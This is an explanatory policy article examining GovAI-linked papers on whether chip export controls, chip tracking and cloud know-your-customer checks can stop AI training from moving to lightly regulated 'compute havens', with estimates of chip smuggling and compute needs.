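# The GovAI case that chip controls and cloud customer checks can prevent compute havens

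## What a compute haven is, and what the three papers argue

A compute haven is a country where developers can train large artificial intelligence (AI) models free of the oversight that other countries impose. A strict AI law in one country may achieve little if developers can move the work it covers to another. Researchers at or working with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an organisation that studies AI policy, have given the main reason to think such a move would be expensive and hard to hide. They point out that training the largest models takes a great many specialised chips, and that few companies make these chips or rent them out.

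### Compute, chips and clouds

"Compute" means computing power. Engineers measure it in operations (often abbreviated FLOP), each typically one multiplication or addition of two numbers, and they measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations. Training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes far more compute than running a single copy of the finished model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months over the preceding thirteen years, a 350-million-fold rise. Frontier training means training at or near the largest scale of its time, so the amount of compute it requires keeps rising.

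The work runs on AI chips, high-end data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule aimed at them therefore need not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

One number recurs in the debate: 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to notify the government of training runs above that size. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that such a run would occupy around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The arithmetic is easy to redo:

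chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds)

With the peak speed that Sastry and colleagues give for the H100, 990 trillion operations per second, and the 34 percent utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, the estimate falls to about 38,000 H100s running for three months. That is still tens of thousands of chips, though newer models would reduce the number further.

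Few developers own that much hardware. Most use cloud computing, which means renting the hardware over the internet from a compute provider, a firm that keeps the chips in its own data centres and charges by the hour. The largest providers outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Cloud computing matters here because the customer and the chips can be in different countries.

Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. In October 2022 the US government banned firms from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it tightened the rules a year later. It did so to slow a rival's technological progress, above all military, rather than to make AI training safer.

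### The tax-haven analogy

A tax haven attracts companies by taxing them lightly. A company can book its profit there for legal purposes while its staff and customers stay where they are. A compute haven would work the same way, except that the company would move a training run instead of its profit. Heim and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that Ireland used low corporate tax rates to attract multinationals and that some states, particularly those sceptical of AI risk, may offer light regulation to attract investment.

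In the relevant passages, the researchers write of "lower regulatory environments" and "regulatory flight" rather than "havens". The comparison with tax havens is useful, but companies can move profit through bookkeeping, while a training run cannot move until somebody has put tens of thousands of chips in the host country, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. The GovAI case depends on this difference.

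### Relocation and export-control evasion

Two quite different things can go wrong, and it is easy to run them together.

Suppose country A requires a safety review before any training run above 10^26 operations, and country B does not. A developer in A can lawfully rent a cluster in B and train there without the review. The developer might move its whole business or, more cheaply, just the workload. Heim and colleagues add that compute providers could move too.

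Export-control evasion occurs when a party barred from buying restricted chips gets them, or the use of them, anyway. For example, a Chinese firm that cannot legally buy H100s might get them from a smuggler. Renting is a less clear case, because a firm could defeat the purpose of the controls without breaching them. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that no US rule then stopped Chinese entities from using controlled chips through the cloud.

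Most of the evidence concerns evasion. Sastry and colleagues write that actors were already trying to get around the controls through smuggling, chips the controls don't cover, and cloud access. None of the three papers gives a documented case of relocation. Heim and colleagues leave to future research the questions of how readily the compute market would shift and how far businesses would go to avoid oversight.

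The worry about strict national rules, however, is that developers will relocate, and evidence about smuggling only partly applies to that. A developer facing a strict law at home can comply with it, whereas a smuggler's customer is under a ban and has no lawful way to get chips. Whether the developer leaves instead depends on how burdensome compliance is compared with moving, and counts of seized chips don't measure that. Smuggling figures do help show how well governments can keep chips out of the places they target. This matters for havens because a lax country could fill its data centres from the black market. Sastry and colleagues suggest that malicious actors might seek out black-market chips in smaller countries to exploit differences in regulation.

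### The three papers

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at GovAI, wrote the first of the three papers in October 2023, for the US government. They proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea from banking. A compute provider would have to verify who a very large customer is and who owns it, keep records, and report high-risk cases. Egan and Heim wanted to close the cloud gap in the chip controls and to help the government learn early about frontier training, wherever the risk came from. They discuss the danger of customers going abroad in a few sentences about international partners.

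Sastry and colleagues followed on 14 February 2024 with a much broader and less committed paper. They argue that compute is a good target for regulation because chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical things that a government can detect, count and withhold, and because their supply chain is very concentrated. They sketch a dozen possible policies, from a chip registry to an international research project, and discuss at length what could go wrong, including the concentration of power and threats to privacy. They say they differ about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable.

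In March 2024 Heim and colleagues returned to the subject of cloud computing. They treat compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks are in the fight against money laundering. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. They present this as a conceptual model that is not yet ready to implement, and acknowledge that they do not explore its international side in detail. That is a considerable gap for anyone who wants to use their work against compute havens, which are an international problem by definition.

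"GovAI researchers" is an imprecise label for the people who wrote these papers. The February paper has nineteen authors, of whom five listed OpenAI as an affiliation, four listed GovAI, and several others were at Cambridge. OpenAI is one of the companies that any such regime would regulate. Three of the March paper's eight authors listed GovAI. Only Heim and Egan worked on all three papers. Both 2024 papers carry a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so it is safer to attribute a claim to a paper than to an institution or to individual authors.

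### The argument in five steps

Put together, the three papers support an argument that runs like this:

1. Frontier training needs very many advanced chips in large facilities.
2. Few firms make those chips.
3. Most developers rent their chips from a few providers, which already record how much each customer uses.
4. Governments that control the supply of chips can make it depend on oversight in the country that receives them.
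5. Therefore governments can see offshore evasion and make it costly.

This is a reconstruction. No one of the papers states the argument whole, and the support for the steps is uneven.

Sastry and colleagues provide most of the support for the first premise. The chips in a training run must exchange data constantly and at high speed, so developers put them in one place, which draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. They also explain how the premise could weaken. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and better ways of splitting a run between sites could remove the need for one huge facility. So the premise holds for the frontier but not for any fixed level of capability. A country that could never host the largest run of the year might well host a repeat of one from a few years before, and that earlier model may already have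 been dangerous.

The second premise is about the chip industry, where one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

The third relies on billing. A provider that charges by the chip-hour knows which kind of chip each customer used and for how long, and Egan and Heim note that it can convert those figures into total operations without looking at the customer's code or data. This is less reliable when a developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, because the firm keeping the records is also the customer. Heim and colleagues say that such firms may need direct inspection.

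The three papers discuss the fourth premise only briefly. Egan and Heim mention the threat of withholding American chips as a last resort after diplomacy, and Heim and colleagues devote a paragraph to supplying chips only to countries that adopt the oversight scheme. Sastry and colleagues observe that the few countries that control the supply chain could make compute harder to get for states that fail to regulate AI.

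If the first three premises hold, a government knows where the chips are and who is using them. That is most of what it needs to stop evasion by a barred party, because the law already prohibits the use and the government only has to detect it. It is not enough to stop a developer that has lawfully relocated to country B, where a provider can identify the customer correctly, log every chip-hour, and still have no rule under which to refuse. Country A could bind its own providers wherever they operate, which would cover a large share of the world's big data centres if country A is the United States. But the developer could then rent from a provider from another country. Only the fourth premise involves putting pressure on country B to change its own rules, and the papers develop it least.

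The conclusion is also more modest than "prevent" suggests. Detecting offshore training and making it more expensive would deter some of it, but a developer with enough money and enough reason to leave could still pay to train offshore.

### The condition: adoption by many countries

Heim and colleagues say in their executive summary that their proposal's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI activity may otherwise migrate to places with less stringent oversight. If one country acts alone, they argue, even one with as large a share of the cloud market as the United States, providers and customers have a reason to shift to "lower regulatory environments". Data centres are already spread across many countries and customers reach them remotely, so the market could move without much trouble, and the riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave. The strict country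 would then lose business and the ability to monitor the activity it set out to watch.

Egan and Heim had made much the same point five months earlier, but were more optimistic about the short run. They thought American dominance of cloud computing would at first give even a purely domestic scheme global influence. Over time, they expected the customers who most value privacy to move to other providers and the American lead to shrink.

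Both papers on customer checks warn that strict oversight by one country could lead to compute havens, and both propose that other countries adopt the same rules to prevent this. Because the proposal depends on other countries doing so, the papers don't show that a single country can regulate frontier training alone without driving it abroad.

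## Concentrated chip supply: can offshore capacity be seen and denied?

To stop frontier training abroad, a government would have to find the chips that developers use for it and keep more from reaching them. Sastry and colleagues think compute suits both tasks better than anything else that goes into an AI model, and they give four reasons. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if need be by unplugging it. It is quantifiable: an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. And a handful of companies dominate its supply chain. The paper grades the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, in the same way:

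| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These grades are judgements rather than measurements. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but two developers cannot use the same chip at the same time. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. There is no good unit for measuring talent (citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers), and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may track people or tell them where to work.

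The bottom row matters for havens because a trained model is a set of files, and a developer that trains one abroad can copy it anywhere. A government that relies on chip controls therefore has to act before training ends.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Making a chip involves lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. TSMC buys those machines and makes chips that other firms design. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for processes of 10 nanometres and below, with Samsung holding the rest. They put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, at more than 90 percent.

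Nvidia now has a serious rival by volume in Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Based on the figures in *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google's partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. (Epoch AI converts chips of different speeds into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up.) In *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or just under 6 million a quarter.

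Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. China still depends on ASML and TSMC. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

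So the second premise, that few firms make the chips, still holds, but it helps some governments more than others. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries combined. A small state that hoped to become a haven would start with a small fraction of that. But if the strict country were European, the obvious place for a developer to go would be the United States, which already has most of the chips.

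### Finding the buildings

An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts. The 60,000 H100s that *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes for a run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 77 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. That is close to the largest class of data centre when the papers came out. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 sites above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A site that large needs permits, a large allocation of power and up to several billion dollars, so it is hard to build one without leaving records.

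Outsiders can now estimate a data centre's computing capacity from public evidence. For *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a public directory of AI data centres, Epoch AI examined satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It used a model to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat that must be removed. It then converted power into computing capacity using company disclosures and what was known of the chips available to Huawei. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of power and the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, which it puts at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

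Though only seven percent, 81,000 H100-equivalents is on paper more than enough for a run of 10^26 operations, so a site far from the frontier could train a model of the size that President Biden's order covered.

Coverage is also patchy in China, the country that most interests the US government. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A builder might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground, and thought that hiding one there would add a lot to the cost.

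Even a complete map of data centres would not show what anyone was training. Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers, and those with AI chips may spend most of their time running finished models for users. Amazon's cloud business once said this made up 90 percent of its machine-learning work. Network traffic can help distinguish the two activities, because serving users requires constant internet traffic while a training run mostly reads data stored on site. But the operator holds that evidence, and a satellite cannot collect it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so knowing who owns the chips doesn't show who is training on them either. Satellite images can help a government decide which sites to ask about, but it then needs the operator's records or an inspection to find out what the chips are being used for.

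### A registry of chips

A government could also track the chips themselves. One policy Sastry and colleagues sketch is an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, perhaps a hard-to-forge physical fingerprint. Auditors could then compare the registry with the chips in the racks, and the last registered owner could be liable for any missing chips.

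Some chips might never enter the ledger. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", by analogy with guns that have no serial number, and think they are unlikely because almost nobody can build a factory anywhere near the state of the art. A known factory might under-report its output, but inspectors could put instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

Events have supported the GovAI case more on secret factories than on known ones. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, parts that US controls were meant to keep from Huawei. A registry that began with finished chips would have missed these parts. SMIC's factories are publicly known, but a registry would include their output only if China joined.

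Outsiders have worked out a lot about where the most advanced chips go, but a great many chips have gone missing. Dorsey (2026), a former analyst at the Heritage Foundation, argued for location checks in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* and exaggerated in complaining that "we have no idea where they go".

### How many chips get past the controls

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or at most a few thousand. It also expected the trade to be lucrative (CNAS 2023). For CNAS (2025), Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which they took to imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warned that the data were patchy. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90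 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000.

The most thorough estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers smuggling up to the end of 2025 and combines two methods. The first, on the export side, starts with allegations from indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for false reports and shipments that never arrived, then scales up for undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each sold, giving a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

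That range is wide largely because the share of smuggling that is discovered is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent but allows anything from 10 to 80, relying partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud because it has nothing closer. Trade statistics provide a separate check on part of the flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

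Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors have indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case rests on reporting by Bloomberg rather than an indictment. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published in April 2026. A smaller case, against the firm Hao Global, had ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s.

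The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, so the controls have kept China far behind. But it is eleven times the 60,000 H100s in the 10^26 calculation. Dealers sold much of it in small lots, which makes it less useful for one big run, but a haven that could attract even a tenth of that flow would have a large cluster. None of the estimates counts the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, mostly legally.

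### Checking where a chip is

Enforcement is weak partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, has very few resources for tracking chips through many countries and companies, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Location verification would automate some of this tracking by using the chips themselves. In the strictest version, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delays on the line can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

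In May 2025, eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks of this general kind (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Timed signals are only one option, and the department could settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal background, makes the good objection that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced.

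The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The technical objection looks weak, since timed checks have already worked in demonstrations on H100s.

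The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, a step that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 5 December Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

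Even if it passes, the Act will do little about a haven that buys its chips legally. It would show where a chip is but would not stop it from working there, and Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the Act's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. An H100 sold legally to a country with no AI law would pass every check. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee lists larger and faster shipments to partner countries among the expected benefits.

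The chokepoint exists under either policy, but denial also depends on whether Washington wants to use it. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any it had allowed there before. McGuire criticises the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Another of the three measures would block sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

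### China's own chips

Sastry and colleagues concede that cutting a country off gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which outsiders could not control. China is trying to build one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much slower, so their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will produce.

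The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. With no other source, Huawei might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's production in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Other Chinese firms also design AI chips, but they compete for the same memory.

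Training on these chips is harder than you would expect from the totals. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei hardware but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that is plausible.

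The risk of havens depends on whether China has chips to spare. On paper, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, sold to a third country, would be enough for a 10^26 run there, and no American registry or location check would cover those chips. Exports on that scale seem unlikely while Chinese developers are themselves short of chips and still buy from Nvidia when they can, but that could change by 2030.

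### Scattered training and cheaper training

Developers could split a run among several sites instead of using one large facility. Ten sites with 6,000 H100s each would draw less than 8 megawatts apiece before cooling, far less than the kind of building that is easy to pick out. Sastry and colleagues expected progress in splitting runs but thought that training across huge numbers of scattered consumer chips was still infeasible in 2024. China has since switched on a computing network that links 40 cities. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, the network is supposed to achieve 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but that figure does not show that it has completed a frontier run. Splitting a run makes satellite images less useful but does not reduce the number of chips needed, so the supply chain remains as important as before.

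The more serious problem is that training is becoming more efficient, which reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch AI's *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster Than Any Other Transformative Technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using models, not training them, and it reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods, so the number of chips needed for training would not necessarily fall at the same rate. But even if the compute needed to train a model to a given level fell by only two-thirds a year, a run that takes 60,000 chips today would take 20,000 next year and about 2,200 in three years. A smuggler or a medium-sized company could obtain that many.

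Sastry and colleagues reply that, as long as more compute makes better models, the few developers who can afford the most compute will build the best ones, and governments can regulate those developers through their chips. Spending so far supports this argument. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

That helps little if the danger comes from a model reaching a certain level of capability. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is no safer because a better one exists in another country. Sastry and colleagues partly anticipate this, and suggest that society use its most powerful compute to build defences before the same capabilities become cheap. The delay would be valuable if society used it this way.

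The reply does not rule out a haven that repeats the frontier runs of a few years ago, or one that specialises in narrow models. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Some developers could modify an existing model instead of training their own. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose files were public, with $200 and a single GPU. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls cannot reliably restrict work this small and that it needs other kinds of regulation.

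A haven at the frontier would be much harder to create. It would need hundreds of thousands of new chips, and nobody has smuggled that many to a single site. It would more likely buy them openly, under an export licence, from suppliers with no legal reason to refuse.

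## Know-your-customer checks at cloud providers

Even when a chip is sold openly to a foreign data centre, the operator knows who is renting it. Egan and Heim proposed a system of checks based on that knowledge. When they wrote in 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

### How the scheme would work

The government would first set a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so that the rules would cover only a handful of models. Officials would review the threshold regularly, and could lower it if algorithms became more efficient or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

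The provider would then track each customer's usage by converting billed chip-hours into operations, and might set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without having passed the identity checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expect this to happen rarely, because a customer who wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and most customers will either stay far below the threshold or plan to exceed it from the start.

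The checks resemble those for opening a company bank account. The provider would ask for the company's proof of incorporation and its directors' names. It would also identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or controls it in practice. It would compare the answers with government registries, and ask what the compute is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it.

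Providers would report customers who show certain warning signs to the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs such as being on a US sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than leading models normally need. After a report, the government could order the provider to pause or end the service.

Egan and Heim prefer renting chips to selling them, mainly because a provider can cut off a customer's access. The United States cannot take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of controlled chips through the cloud, which a July 2023 bill proposed. They thought American providers would lose business while Chinese customers built their own capacity or rented elsewhere, where the United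 States could not monitor them.

Revoking access does not affect a model the customer has already downloaded, so the warnings have to come early enough for somebody to act before the download.

### A run of 10^26 operations

A customer would need about 38,200 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 in a footnote, but that figure does not follow from these inputs. That many H100s would finish in 57 days at 34 percent utilisation, or in 90 days at 22 percent.

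The price in Sastry and colleagues' paper needs correcting too. Their $100 million fits a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the same inputs give roughly $520 million for 10^26. As a rough check, a 10^26 run takes 83 million chip-hours, so $100 million would mean renting an H100 for $1.21 an hour, well below the going rate in early 2024. The corrected run uses fewer chips but has a bigger bill, and a provider is very unlikely to overlook a customer who spends half a billion dollars.

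If the run proceeds at a steady rate, the 50 percent warning comes on day 45 and the 80 percent warning on day 72. That leaves 18 days to complete any outstanding checks, which is not long if several layers of companies conceal the owner.

These dates also assume that the provider knows the utilisation. If it had only the bill and counted every chip at full speed, it would record 10^26 operations on day 31, when the customer had performed about a third of that. Billing data therefore gives an upper limit, and overestimating is the safer error. The limit holds only if the provider uses the right top speed, since an H100 runs about twice as fast on the 8-bit arithmetic that some developers now use. Experiments inflate the count further. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times the compute of the final training run.

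### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers and rated how feasible each was in 2024, based partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Role | Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeping | Keep data on customers and usage | High; providers already do it |
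| Verifying | Confirm who the customer is | Likely feasible |
| Verifying | Tell large-scale training from inference | Likely feasible |
| Verifying | Count the compute used | Feasible |
| Verifying | Check training data or safety tests | Not possible without seeing customers' code or data |
| Enforcing | Cut off an account | High |
| Enforcing | Block a particular model | Not possible without seeing customers' code or data |

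A provider would distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) by looking at how the chips behave, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Customers would also declare what they were doing, and the provider would investigate if the declaration didn't match its measurements.

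The experimental support is encouraging but indirect. Classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, but they were not tested on detecting a frontier run that a customer does not want to declare. Heim and colleagues add that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If five of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were frontier runs, a 5 percent error rate would produce about 50 false alarms.

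The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. Developers now spend much more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well. Producing the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. Heim and colleagues' rating covers the initial stage of training, so a provider that looked only for the pattern they describe could miss a growing share of training.

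Counting compute is easier because the provider does not need to know what the work is. It can use billing records, counters on the chips, the flow of data in and out of their memory, and their power consumption. A customer could disguise some of these signals, which would probably slow training, but could hardly falsify how many chips it rented and for how long.

The last kind of verification matters most to a government with a strict AI law. Such a law might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A provider could refuse to start a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, but the provider could not tell whether the developer had run the tests. Confidential computing might eventually help. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area where code runs out of the provider's sight, and a customer could use it to prove that a test took place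 without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated this in commercial use. Providers already sell the same technology as a way to keep themselves from seeing customers' data, so its spread could make oversight harder at first.

### The banking precedent

Such checks have had mixed results in banking. The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report large transactions, but regulators did not enforce the requirement from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

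Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations. These would have to be far larger than the 1985 penalty of $500,000, which is about a thousandth of the price of the run described above. Egan and Heim also suggest paying whistleblowers, because officials will know much less about data centres than the companies they supervise do.

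Bank customers evaded reporting rules mainly by "structuring". Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice Congress made a crime. A developer could similarly split a project across several accounts or cloud providers, or use shell companies to pose as separate customers.

The first proposed safeguard is the provider's own fraud checks, which should link accounts that belong to the same customer. Providers could also compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the names on both lists. Competition law may restrict these comparisons, so Egan and Heim want official guidance on what it allows. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computation used. A developer that moves from one provider to the next might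 stay below the threshold for total computation at each, but each provider could still see that the developer was using a cluster fast enough for a frontier training run.

Egan and Heim were counting on a federal rule to help against shell companies. From January 2024, it would make companies registered in the United States report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider would now have less official data to check a customer's answers against. Banks still have to identify the owners of business accounts, though FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to change how often they collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

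Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Checks on compute should cost a tiny fraction of that, because few customers can afford frontier training. But with so few such customers, cloud providers have less room for error than banks. A bank is doing well if it misses only one money launderer in a hundred, while a single customer missed by a cloud provider may be responsible for the year's only dangerous training run.

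### Developers that own their chips

The third premise in the GovAI case is that most developers rent compute from a few providers. This is truer of developers in general than of those at the frontier. Five companies own 71 percent of AI compute by Epoch AI's count, so a regulator would have few firms to supervise. But two of the five, Google and Meta, train their models on their own chips, and xAI built Colossus 2 for its Grok models.

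Other developers have close ties to the company that rents them chips. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. These providers have invested in their customers, so they would lose an investment as well as a large account if they cut one off. They may therefore be reluctant to report a violation.

Heim and colleagues insist that a company must not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Egan and Heim also want the option of covering in-house computing, but they think the president would probably have to grant new legal authority to do so. Neither paper explains how a company would credibly check itself.

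This gap is a problem for the argument about havens, because a company with data centres in several countries can move a training run abroad without renting computing power. Customer checks would not cover that run, though the company's home government could still inspect the company directly.

### Privacy and competitiveness

Cloud customers pay partly for secrecy, and AI developers have valuable secrets. Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash against any rule that seriously affects privacy. They propose relying on information that providers already hold, such as the number and type of chips and how they are connected, without inspecting code or data. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, while the customers here are a few large companies.

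That answer is good for usage data but weaker for identity checks. Egan and Heim's list of what providers might collect includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of owners and key staff. Few people would be affected as long as the threshold stayed high.

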